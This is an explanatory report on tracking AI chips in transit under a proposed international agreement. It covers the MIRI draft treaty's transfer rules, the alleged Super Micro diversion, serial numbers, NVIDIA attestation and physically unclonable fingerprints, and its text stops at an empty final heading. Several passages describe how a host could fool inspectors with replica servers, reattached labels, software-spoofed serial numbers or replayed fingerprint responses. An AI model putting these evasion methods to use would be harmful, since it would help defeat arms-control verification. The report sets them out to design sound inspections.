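# Chain of custody and tamper-evident tracking for AI chips in transit and storage

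## What inspectors need to know when an AI chip moves

AI chips are processors designed to train and run AI models. Frontier models need thousands of them and very few firms can make them, so most proposals for international agreements on AI depend on tracking the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. When a chip moves, the registry is no longer accurate, and someone has to show that the chip that arrives is the one on the list and that nobody altered or used it along the way.

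When an AI chip moves, the evidence inspectors need comes from a chain of custody, which is the documented and physically protected sequence of holders and places an item passes through. The host is the state or company that holds the chips. An inspector checks the host's declarations on behalf of the other parties to the agreement.

Suppose a host owns 1,000 H100s, AI chips designed by the American company NVIDIA, in 125 servers of eight chips each. Under an agreement, it must move them from site A, an ordinary data centre, to facility B, which inspectors monitor. The journey takes 48 hours. At 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 a chip, the load is worth about $31 million.

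### From die to rack

People use the word "chip" for several objects, one inside another. The innermost is the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists the H100's die at 814 square millimetres, with 80 billion transistors. The thousand dies in the shipment would cover about 0.8 square metres, the size of a small desktop.

The die shares a package with its memory. TechPowerUp describes a single die with up to six memory stacks around it. The version used in eight-chip servers has five stacks, totalling 80 gigabytes, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. The package sits on a small circuit board, and the two together form the accelerator module, which is the unit people count when they count "H100s" in a data centre.

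A server holds eight modules. NVIDIA's DGX H100 also contains two conventional processors, switches that connect the accelerators, and storage drives. A comparable Lenovo server is 35 centimetres high, 48 wide and 92 deep, and weighs about 103 kilograms. The accelerators sit in a separate "GPU shuttle" that accounts for about 73 kilograms of that weight, so someone can take the chips without taking the whole server. In use, servers are mounted in racks, which are standard 19-inch cabinets like those shown in NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure*.

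Without opening anything, an inspector in a data hall can see only racks, the fronts of servers and any labels that face outward. On a loading dock, where the servers have been taken out of the racks and boxed, the inspector sees only 125 boxes with stickers on them, holding about 13 tonnes of servers. To reach a module, someone must unpack and open a server, and even then a heat sink covers the package and the die. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) accounts for this in its plan for video inspections, which lets the auditor ask staff to open particular racks or servers and show a random sample of chips by serial number.

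An agreement about chips would therefore have inspectors looking mostly at boxes.

### The transfer rules in one draft agreement

The most detailed rules for such a move are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to run verification. Within 120 days, each party would have to bring every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, into a declared facility. Three eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, and the example shipment is more than sixty times the limit.

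Large data centres could stay in place under monitoring. Smaller collections of chips might have to move, and Article V sets the following rules for them.

- **Paragraph 4** gives inspectors access to sites, transport hubs and records while the host consolidates its chips, and lets them accompany the domestic authorities during transfers. The technical body "may require chain-of-custody records".
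- **Paragraph 5** obliges each party to file a register of its clusters, with the location, type, quantity and interconnects of the chips and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". The party must update it at least every 90 days.
- **Paragraph 6** demands 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international. The technical body must approve the move first, and inspectors get the chance to watch it. If the chips cross a border, sender and receiver coordinate routing, custody and receipt with the technical body. In an emergency the host may move first and notify as soon as practicable.
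- **Paragraph 7** treats broken, surplus or retired chips as working chips until the technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction.

The notice period matters because a 48-hour journey fits easily between two register updates, so the register alone could be almost three months out of date when the trucks leave. A facility could also use transit to explain a missing chip, telling an inspector who asks for it that it shipped yesterday. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests a minimum holding period between receipt and dispatch to counter this excuse. Advance approval also counters it, since the inspector already knows which chips should be in transit. The drawback is that a host planning to cheat also has two weeks to prepare.

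Paragraph 7 of the draft requires the host to produce chips for inspectors even if they arrive dead. If the host could remove dead chips from its register on its own word, it could divert a working chip and claim it had broken in transit. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators at an American supercomputing centre in which staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a host with 1,000 chips would replace four or five a year and almost certainly none in any given 48 hours, though rough handling could cause more failures.

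All this is still a proposal, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. They offer the text as an illustration, call many of its numbers guesses, and leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would have to write. The technical body *may* demand custody records, but the draft does not specify what those records must contain. The four paragraphs also include no method for verifying that a sealed carton holds what the host declared.

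### Five claims inside "the chip arrived intact"

According to Baker, a verifier of chip accounts would want to know the quantity of chips, their location, and their integrity, meaning that they still have the hardware features they should. A finer division helps when chips are moving, because a host that reports "all 1,000 arrived intact" is making five claims, any of which could be false even if the other four are true.

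| Claim | How it could fail alone in the example shipment |
|---|---|
| Each chip is the same chip | The host exchanges eight H100s for eight other H100s with copied serial numbers. Facility B receives 1,000 unaltered chips and the paperwork matches. |
| Nothing in or around it was removed or replaced | Someone opens a server at a rest stop and swaps its storage drives. Every accelerator is the original, and none has run. |
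| None is missing | One server leaves the truck and a clerk at B signs for 125 anyway. The remaining 992 chips are genuine and untouched. |
| None ran on the way | The trucks stop for a day at a building with enough power and cooling. Staff connect the servers, run a job, and pack them up again. |
| Both ends' records agree | All 1,000 chips arrive untouched, but a clerk at A mistyped a serial number. |

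In the third and fifth rows, the records are misleading. In one, chips are gone but the records match, and in the other, the records conflict but nobody has done anything wrong. Matching paperwork is useful evidence, but an inspector who relied on it alone would sometimes clear a dishonest host or accuse an honest one.

Three of the claims are also negative, namely that nothing was replaced, no chips are missing, and no chips were run. No single observation can prove a negative claim, though one counterexample can disprove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the general challenges of verifying AI agreements. For chips in transit, the inspector therefore needs evidence about all 48 hours and all 125 servers, including the servers that nobody opened.

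Baker points out that random sampling finds cheating quickly when the bad items are a sizeable share of the total. If the host has replaced 25 of the 125 servers with replicas, opening ten at random gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one replica. If it has replaced only three, they would have to open 67, more than half the load, for the same chance. Three is the smallest number of eight-chip servers that makes a covered cluster under the MIRI draft, and a host could also reach that total by taking one server from each of three shipments. Sampling at the destination is therefore good at catching wholesale substitution but rather poor at catching a host that takes a few servers at a time.

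### Who might cheat

How much proof is enough depends on whom the inspector suspects.

One server holds about $250,000 worth of accelerators, and a thief looking for chips to sell will find a truck in a lay-by an easier target than a guarded data hall. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that taking chips during transport will become easier as the number needed for a violation falls, although they see no cluster size at which chip tracking as a whole stops working. A thief does not write the receiving log at facility B, so if a server disappears, the count comes up short and the two ends' records disagree. Host and inspector both want to know what happened, so the inspector can reasonably rely on the host's guards, cameras and paperwork. The video cameras, GPS devices and vehicle security that Baker lists for the transit leg would help considerably against this kind of theft.

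A company that cheats controls the warehouse and the paperwork. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three men associated with the server maker Super Micro (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the conspirators sent large numbers of them on to China in unmarked boxes without the required US licences. They allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team, then used some of them again for a US Commerce Department inspection. Warehouse cameras recorded two men preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to lift and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and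 Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the visit.

These are allegations, though one of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

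If the indictment is right, an inspector who only counted boxes and checked labels and documents could have found everything in order while the real servers were in another country. The first of the five claims would have been false even though the evidence for the third and fifth looked fine. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the people who receive them, look for tampered stickers, and physically test that the equipment works. They rate a paper trail on its own as meaningful only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. An inspector checking a company therefore needs some evidence that the company did not produce. The inspector can usually find some, because the company does not run the customs service, the carriers or the police.

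A state can control the road, the guards at both ends and the officials who stamp the forms, so it can issue genuine documents for a false shipment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for sophisticated, well-resourced governments that try to subvert the checks. The MIRI draft also acknowledges that consolidation gives limited assurance about a country that deliberately undermines its own consolidation. Remote location checks cannot replace watching the cargo, because they work only when the chip has power and a network connection.

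A state can also disguise a diversion as a theft. If it diverted two servers, it could report that bandits took them, just as an honest government would after a real robbery. To address this, Baker proposes requiring security along the whole supply chain, so that quiet theft becomes hard and any loss points to a particular vehicle or facility, its owner and the state that hosts it. That helps investigators decide where to look, but it does not settle whether the loss was a theft or a diversion if the investigators work for the suspect.

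How much an observation proves therefore depends on who is suspected. If facility B reports receiving 125 servers and the worry is thieves, that report more or less settles the count. If the worry is the company, inspectors would want to count the servers themselves and switch some of them on, controlling the test so that it does not cast doubt on the claim that nothing ran. If the worry is the state, inspectors would need to have identified the chips at site A before departure, and then either stayed with the load for 48 hours or protected it with devices that the host could not open or copy unnoticed. The host may have honest reasons to refuse some of this, such as protecting the data on the storage drives.

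## Labels, serial numbers and keys as proof of identity

Before the trucks leave site A, an inspector has to record which 1,000 chips are on board, in a form that a colleague can check at facility B two days later. A chip at B has the same identity as a chip recorded at A only if it is the same piece of silicon, not just another H100 that can do the same work. If inspectors didn't distinguish between individual chips, a host could replace a healthy H100 with a failing or altered one, or show one chip to inspectors at two sites and have them count it twice.

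Inspectors need a unique identifier, which is any mark, number, key or physical feature that distinguishes one chip from all others. They also need enrolment, the first trusted recording of that identifier, because every later check compares a new reading with the enrolled one. The MIRI draft does not rank the identifiers it accepts. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have a printed label, numbers that the hardware reports when powered, and a secret key inside the silicon. The label is far easier to imitate than the key.

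### Printed labels

A guide from NVIDIA (2023) shows owners where to find the serial number of a graphics processing unit (GPU). The label's position varies between models. On the plug-in card version of the H100 GPU, the label is on the rear plate near the mounting bracket and includes a bar code. An inspector who opens nothing can read only the label on the server or carton.

Reading a label requires a torch and perhaps a bar-code scanner. It needs no power or network connection, can be done on a loading dock, and reveals almost nothing that the host might want to keep secret. At 20 seconds each, 125 carton labels take about 40 minutes.

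Scanning a label and finding the expected number proves that a sticker with that number is on the object. This helps catch honest mistakes, such as a clerk loading the wrong pallet, and tracing schemes for electronic parts and medicines use such numbers. A matching number is weak evidence of what the object is, because anyone who knows the number can print another label with it.

### The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

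The Super Micro prosecution is the best-documented test of labels against a company that wanted to deceive. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the conspirators diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025, as part of a $2.5 billion scheme. The manufacturer audited the servers in August 2025, and prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at replicas. AsiaOne dates the staging for the later Commerce Department inspection to December 2025 and reports that the indictment accuses the broker Ting-Wei Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit.

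Prosecutors have published few details of what either set of inspectors did, but the alleged preparations suggest that the conspirators expected them to check the number of servers, their outward shape, the manufacturer's boxes and the serial-number labels. Those checks can establish that the declared warehouse holds the right number of plausible objects with the right labels, but not that any of them contains a working processor or that the serial numbers belong to the objects that carry them. Prosecutors describe the staging for the Commerce inspection as an attempt to pass it and do not say whether it worked.

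Because the replicas did not work, almost any test that required electricity would have exposed them.

Most of this account remains an allegation, and no jury has yet weighed the evidence about the inspections. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Constantin reports that a court will sentence Sun in September 2027. The co-founder, Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Liaw's trial was due in November 2026, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was delayed to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury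 subpoena that might bear on Liaw's defence.

### Numbers that the hardware reports

An administrator can identify the GPUs in a running server with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's management program. It reports several numbers for each GPU, which NVIDIA defines in the program's manual. The serial number matches the one printed on the board's label. The UUID (universally unique identifier) is not printed on any label, so someone who has only seen the outside of the hardware will not know it. NVIDIA describes both as globally unique and immutable. A third number, the per-device identifier, is 64 bits long.

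The program runs only on a server with an operating system and NVIDIA's driver. Inspectors can also read serial numbers through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use to manage a server remotely. The NVIDIA guide gives instructions for Dell, HPE and Lenovo controllers, and warns that some controllers cannot list a GPU's serial number. Either way, someone must unpack the server, plug it in and log in with the host's credentials. Inspectors could do this at site A before departure and at facility B after arrival, but not in the truck.

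A correct reading proves, as a label cannot, that working electronics in or behind the server returned the expected number. Such a reading would have exposed a non-working replica. Comparing the reported number with the printed one also catches a label on the wrong module.

The weakness of this check is that the number the device reports is unsigned. It reaches the screen through a driver, an operating system and perhaps a management controller, all run by the host. NVIDIA describes the number stored in the device as "immutable", but a host that controls the software could make the screen display a different one. Inspectors could remove part of this problem by starting the server from their own drive, but the host may object, and the number would still pass through the server's firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware). The check would be enough for most companies' honest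 inventories, but an unsigned number adds little protection against cheating by a state.

### Signed answers from a key inside the chip

Anyone who has read a serial number can repeat it, but a chip can prove that it holds a secret key without revealing the key. The chip signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attestation is a statement that a chip signs in this way, using a secret key stored inside it.

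*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, describes how NVIDIA fuses a device identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. The certificate is a signed statement that the corresponding public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device.

1. **Fresh challenge.** The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU must include that nonce in its report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that NVIDIA's checking software returns, has a separate entry for whether the two match. A report that the host saved last month would contain an old nonce and fail.
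2. **Signature.** When the GPU starts up, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. It signs the report with this key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so the verifier can trace the report back to the fused secret.
3. **Certificate chain.** The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, for the attestation key, the device, the NVIDIA unit that provisioned it, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. The root certificate signs itself, so the verifier has to trust it from the start. The driver supplies a copy, but the verifier replaces it with its own, in case someone has compromised the driver.
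4. **Revocation check.** The verifier asks an online NVIDIA service whether each certificate is still in force. The possible answers are good, revoked and unknown, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, and the sample answer there is valid for 24 hours. An answer obtained at site A would expire halfway through the journey, so inspectors at facility B would have to ask again.
5. **Firmware comparison.** The report contains 64 records with hashes, or short digital digests, of components such as firmware and configuration. The verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

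If all five steps succeed, the verifier knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware has just signed the report, but not whether that GPU is one of the enrolled chips, or which one. If the host had replaced eight of the 1,000 H100s with other genuine H100s, the replacements would pass. Inspectors would catch the exchange only by comparing each device's identity with the list from site A. They should enrol the device identity certificate rather than the attestation key, which depends on the firmware and could change after a legitimate update.

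The reliability of the check also depends on whose computer runs it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a procedure in which the verifier runs on the same server as the GPU. This suits a customer who rents the machine and has secured a protected part of it. Inspectors would do better to choose the nonce and check the signatures on their own equipment, because a "passed" result on the host's screen is no stronger evidence than an unsigned serial number.

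Attestation requires more specialized equipment than reading a serial number, at least for the H100. NVIDIA's *Attestation* specifies a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software environment that the server's main processor protects even from the server's owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that this requires particular Intel or AMD processors. An H100 cannot be attested this way while it is in a server without one. In a suitable eight-GPU server, one confidential virtual machine controls all eight GPUs, and the four switches that connect them have their own attestation procedure. The example shipment would therefore require 125 virtual machines, 1,000 GPU reports and 500 switch reports.

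Newer chips are easier to check. NVIDIA now offers a service called Fleet Intelligence, which uses a small program on each server to inventory an owner's GPUs across data centres. According to NVIDIA's installation guide, attestation outside confidential mode is available only on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, and later chips. H100s can appear in the inventory, but without attestation.

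Inspectors can do these checks without running an AI job. In the sequence Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, the system allows ordinary GPU programs to run only after attestation succeeds. The chips must be switched on, though, so the inspectors' records should include that session in case someone later asks whether the chips ran.

A correct result proves that a device with the right secret key signed the report after the inspector chose the nonce. A well-equipped attacker with physical access may be able to defeat a stored key's protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as outside the design's scope.

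### From a matching identifier to a chip in the room

An inspector at facility B who finds a matching identifier can conclude that the chip is there only if four premises hold. Labels, serial numbers and keys differ in how well they support those premises.

| Premise | Printed label | Reported number | Signed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register holds the right identifier for this chip | Depends on enrolment | Depends on enrolment | Depends on enrolment |
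| Nothing else can produce the identifier | False, since anyone can print it | False, since software can display it | True while the key stays secret |
| The identifier belongs to the chip itself | It belongs to a carton, server or board | Depends on the number | It belongs to the silicon |
| The reading comes from the object under inspection, now | True, since the inspector is looking at it | Only if the inspector controls the connection | The answer is recent, but the signer could be elsewhere |

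No technology can establish the first premise. If the host writes the list of identifiers and inspectors first see the chips at site B, a perfect match shows only that the host sent the chips it listed. It could have listed 1,000 old or faulty H100s and kept the good ones. Inspectors therefore have to take the readings themselves at site A, or watch someone take them.

In the Super Micro case, as prosecutors describe it, the manufacturer knew which servers it had sold. The inference still failed at the second and third premises, because the serial numbers were easy to reproduce and were attached to the outside of a box.

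A label supports the fourth premise better than a key does, because an inspector reading a sticker can see what it is stuck to. A signed answer arrives as data through a cable, and the nonce shows when the GPU signed it but not where. If the host's network lies between the inspector and the server, the GPU that signed could be in another building. Inspectors can largely rule this out by disconnecting the server from every network and attaching their own computer directly. The visible server and a signature that must have come from inside it would then together support all four premises, if the enrolment was sound.

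Even then, the conclusion is only that the chip is present. It could have spent part of the journey running in someone else's building.

### When parts change places

When a data centre replaces a failed GPU, the serial number on the server's chassis stays the same, but one GPU inside is different. Inspectors would miss the change if the register listed only chassis numbers, and would not know which of the 125 servers to open if it listed only GPU numbers. The register therefore needs to link each server to its modules and each module to the key in its silicon.

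Not every number used to select a GPU can prove its identity. The nvidia-smi manual recommends the UUID or the bus address for selecting a GPU consistently, since several GPUs on one board can share a board serial number. Either works for an administrator, but an inspector can't use the bus address to identify a chip, because it describes a position in the server, and a replacement chip in the same position could have the same address.

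Serial numbers from management controllers can also be confusing. An inspector can use Redfish, a standard interface for querying these controllers, to get one record for the baseboard that carries the GPU modules and another for each module. In the sample output in NVIDIA's guide, the baseboard and the module have the same serial number. The number may be a placeholder, but inspectors should still record each serial number with the component it describes.

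The link between module and silicon matters because the printed serial number belongs to the board, while the fused key belongs to the die. If someone mounted a different die on the same board, the label would still match but the device certificate would not. Moving the original die to a new board would have the reverse effect. Neither mismatch proves cheating, since a repair could explain it. An honest host can support that explanation with the removed part and a repair record made at the time.

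Attestation can help inspectors check that the parts of a larger assembly are still together. *GPU Claims* includes an optional field that identifies the GPU's links to the switches in its server, so the report from a GPU that had been moved to another server could list different switches. Some of NVIDIA's network cards and newer switches also support attestation, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, and inspectors could enrol those as well. A GPU's report does not authenticate the server's storage drives.

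### Reliance on the maker as issuer

Every certificate chain for these GPUs ends at NVIDIA. The company issues the device certificates, runs the revocation service, publishes the firmware reference values and writes the verification software. Another company's verifier may still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's verification service, for example, forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service for a verdict and returns an error if that service is unavailable. NVIDIA also does not support certificates from other issuers for the separate security chips it uses in some equipment.

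A customer renting GPUs can accept this, since NVIDIA has little reason to vouch for counterfeits of its own products. An agreement between rival states requires more trust in the issuer. NVIDIA is an American company, so a Chinese inspector checking American data centres would have to trust that it had not, at its government's request, kept copies of device keys or issued valid certificates for devices it should not have certified. An American inspector checking Chinese-made chips would have the same worry about their maker. The problem exists even if every maker has done nothing wrong so far, because a government could apply pressure after the agreement takes effect.

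An issuer could also make an honest host look bad by revoking a working chip's certificate. If NVIDIA did this, the chip would fail the check even though it was where the host had declared it. Putting the certificate on hold would produce a warning instead. Neither result is evidence that a chip is missing, so an agreement would need a rule for what inspectors do next. Someone would also have to keep renewing the certificates of the revocation service's servers for as long as an agreement relied on them. In NVIDIA's sample revocation response, the server's certificate ran from October 2023 to October 2026.

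Inspectors can rely less on NVIDIA by recording each device's public key at site A. At site B, they then only need to check that the device holds the matching private key, which they can do without contacting NVIDIA. They would still have to trust NVIDIA that the device was genuine to begin with and that nobody has a copy of its private key.

The treaty's technical body could also act as a second issuer, certifying the chips it had enrolled on hardware that allowed it. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, treats the issuer of identity certificates as a role separate from the key inside the device. A second issuer would stop the maker from deciding alone which chips count as valid, but the technical body would still be certifying keys inside hardware that the maker designed.

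Some researchers are trying to identify chips without the maker's key. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) identify GPUs with ordinary software that measures tiny differences in timing, and report that it told distinct Blackwell dies apart with 100% accuracy. The method relies on physical differences between chips, as do physically unclonable functions, which turn random manufacturing variation into a repeatable response. Unlike attestation, it requires the chip to run a measurement program.

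## Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Because of random variation in manufacturing, transistors designed with the same dimensions switch at slightly different voltages, so a signal may cross the same circuit a little faster in one H100 than in another. A physically unclonable function (PUF) measures this variation to produce a repeatable response unique to one device.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) appeals to inspectors because the chip holds no stored number to steal. Herder and Devadas (2014) explain that a PUF derives its secret from a circuit's physical characteristics instead of keeping it in digital memory. The response comes from manufacturing variation that nobody chose and nobody can reproduce in a second chip. An H100's identity key, by contrast, is fused into the chip, and anyone who reads it out can put it in another device. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting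 for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. The drawback of a PUF is noise, since two readings of one chip usually differ a little, while a stored key is identical every time.

A fingerprint has to identify an individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a "GPU-class signature" built from small rounding errors in arithmetic, which is the same on every device of a given model. It could reveal that an H100 had been swapped for a different model, but not for another H100.

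### Optical, memory and delay-based PUFs

Pappu's *Physical One-Way Functions* describes an early optical tag for treaty-limited weapons. The goal was a tag that a cheating state could neither copy nor move to another weapon unnoticed. The tag is a piece of epoxy 10 millimetres square and 2.5 millimetres thick, filled with tiny glass spheres. Laser light scattering off the spheres makes a speckled pattern. A camera records the pattern, and software reduces it to a string of 2,400 bits. Shifting or tilting the laser slightly gives an unrelated string, so one tag can produce about 24 billion strings. The materials cost about a penny, and the tag needs no power.

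Memory start-up PUFs use static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into processors. Each cell contains two small circuits that hold each other at a 0 or a 1. When the power comes on, the cell settles on one of these values depending on tiny differences between its transistors, and most cells settle on the same value every time. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, found that about 86% of the cells on 16 new circuit boards gave the same value in 1,000 consecutive starts. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, found usable start-up patterns in the GTX 295, an older NVIDIA graphics card.

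Delay-based PUFs measure how fast signals travel through a circuit. Gassend, Clarke and colleagues reported in *Silicon Physical Random Functions* that such measurements could reliably authenticate individual programmable chips even when their environment changed considerably. Recent software fingerprints for GPUs work similarly, but they time ordinary operations inside the processor instead of signals in a purpose-built circuit.

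Engineers call the input to a PUF the challenge and the output the response. The challenge is the position and angle of the laser for Pappu's tag, and the range of addresses to read for start-up memory. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) uses the standard terms "weak" for a PUF with few possible challenges and "strong" for one with very many. Recorded responses are ordinary data, so a host could record every response of a weak PUF and play them back from another machine. With a strong PUF, inspectors can enrol the responses to a few secret challenges at site A and repeat those challenges at facility B, if the host could not record the exchange during enrolment. An attacker who collects enough responses may also be able to train a model that predicts the others.

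### How close a match has to be

At enrolment, inspectors record one or more responses from each chip. Later they take a new reading and calculate its distance from the enrolled one. For strings of bits, this distance is usually the share of positions at which the two differ. Unrelated random strings differ at about half their positions, while two readings of the same device should differ at far fewer.

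| Fingerprint | Two readings of one device | Readings of two devices |
|---|---|---|
| Pappu's epoxy tags (same spot, against a different spot or tag) | 25% | 50% |
| Memory start-up on 16 boards (Wang and colleagues) | 2.5% | 47% |
| Memory start-up in GTX 295 GPUs (Van Aubel and colleagues) | about 5% | 40–60% |
| Calculation errors in an overclocked GPU (listed by Li and Merchant) | 10% | 56% |

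The acceptance threshold is the largest distance at which inspectors still treat two readings as coming from the same chip. Setting it too low rejects genuine chips when readings are noisy, and setting it too high lets substitutes pass. Pappu compared 576 strings, read from 144 spots on each of four tags. The curve of distances between repeat readings of one spot crosses the curve for different spots, on the same tag or another, at 41%. With the threshold set there, a reading could have 984 of its 2,400 bits wrong and still pass. The bell curve Pappu fitted to the distances between different spots implies that about three in 1,000 unrelated readings would also pass. Joining the readings from two laser angles narrows that curve, and the same threshold would then admit about one in 18,000. These rates cover only accidental matches, but a generous threshold also helps a forger, whose copy only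 has to be roughly right.

Inspectors who compare readings with a list need only a threshold. Using a chip's fingerprint as a secret key is harder, because every bit must be correct. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, set out methods for getting the same key from any reading close enough to the original. At enrolment, the extractor produces the key and "helper data", which does not have to be secret. Combining the helper data with a later reading reproduces the key.

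Suppose three memory cells start up as 101 and the key is the single bit 1. Repeating the key three times gives 111, and the helper data has a 1 wherever this differs from the cells, so it is 010. If the cells later start up as 100, with one error, flipping the bit marked by the helper data gives 110, and the majority is still 1. Someone who sees only 010 cannot tell whether the cells were 101 and the key 1, or the cells 010 and the key 0, as long as ones and zeros are equally likely.

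The startup values of memory cells are often biased. About 63% of the cells on the boards that Wang and colleagues tested started up as 1, so a guess that a key bit is 1 would be right 63% of the time. Real designs correct for bias and use longer error-correcting codes, some of which can repair a reading with up to 25% of its bits wrong. Even so, Li and Merchant found few studies that measured how much secrecy remains after error correction. Deriving keys from the cells would let inspectors under an agreement keep only public keys, so a leak of their files would not help anyone imitate the chips.

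### The experiment on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel tested whether software alone could fingerprint the H200, a recent data-centre chip from the same generation as the H100. They designed the method to check a chip's location remotely, but the identification step would be the same at facility B.

Their program makes the chip's cores race each other. In each round, one thread per core waits for a short random time, reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows its place in the order, which depends partly on small physical differences between chips. The program repeats this over many rounds and joins the results into one long fingerprint. The verifier supplies a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long they wait, so every seed is a new challenge.

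Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as enrolment and the other two as later checks, then looked for the enrolled fingerprint closest to each check. The closest fingerprint came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they made two runs and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a separate test on eight GPUs, 16 seeds gave clearly different fingerprints, as a challenge-response scheme requires.

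The runs would take little time. Testing the 1,000 H100s one at a time, with eight enrolment runs per chip on one seed, would take about six and a half hours. Paired runs at facility B would take another 97 minutes. Starting up 125 servers would probably take longer.

However, the program always chose the nearest of 24 enrolled GPUs, so it would also have matched an unenrolled GPU to one of them. The 100% figure therefore does not measure how often a substitute would pass inspection. Measuring that requires a threshold for how close a reading must be to count as a match. Readings from different GPUs mostly differed much more than repeated readings from the same GPU, but the repeated readings occasionally varied a lot.

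Tee and Happel want tests on more GPUs and seeds, and expect larger populations to require more runs per chip. They acknowledge that they have not shown that a fingerprint survives transport, a power cycle or a change of temperature, or ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip or speed up the program to gain time. They suggest repeated attempts to break the method and a stock of different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who defeats one would still have to defeat the others. For the example shipment, stability is the most urgent of these problems, because every chip will lose power, travel by truck and start up again.

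*DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of this work, gives some reason for concern. It fingerprinted GPUs through a web browser by timing how long they took to draw a set of points while selected execution units did a slow calculation. Among ten computers with identical NVIDIA GTX 1650 graphics cards, it picked the right one 95.8% of the time, against 10% by chance. To check that the signal came from the processor, the researchers swapped the hard drives of two other computers, which changed nothing. When they swapped the processors, which contained the graphics units, the fingerprints moved with them.

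When Laor and colleagues trained their classifier on one group of ten computers and tested it after a reboot, accuracy was only 50.3%. Some machines kept their fingerprints, while others changed considerably with each restart. A new version of the browser also cut accuracy from about 90% to 60%. Timing a GPU through a browser is cruder than running a program on it directly, so the H200 method may be less affected by such changes. The researchers also built a prototype in which the GPU's workers raced for a lock, much like the H200 race. It reached 98% accuracy in 150 milliseconds, but they report no reboot test for it.

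Measuring the delay between each core and the chip's shared cache may give steadier readings. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) used these delays to tell two L40s apart every time, although the two GPUs' average delays were almost equal. The pattern of delays stayed the same through an hour at full load. Part of the difference probably comes from which two of the design's 144 cores are switched off in each L40. There are at most 10,296 such pairs, too few to tell a million chips apart by that feature alone. Alpay and Başaran also caution that two devices are too few to describe a population.

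The perfect score that Alpay and Alpay reported for Blackwell dies calls for similar caution, because the two dies came from different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, with different numbers of cores. The RTX 5090's pattern barely changed in six hours at full load, which is good evidence of stability, but the result is little evidence that the method could distinguish two H100s.

### Confirming one chip or searching a million

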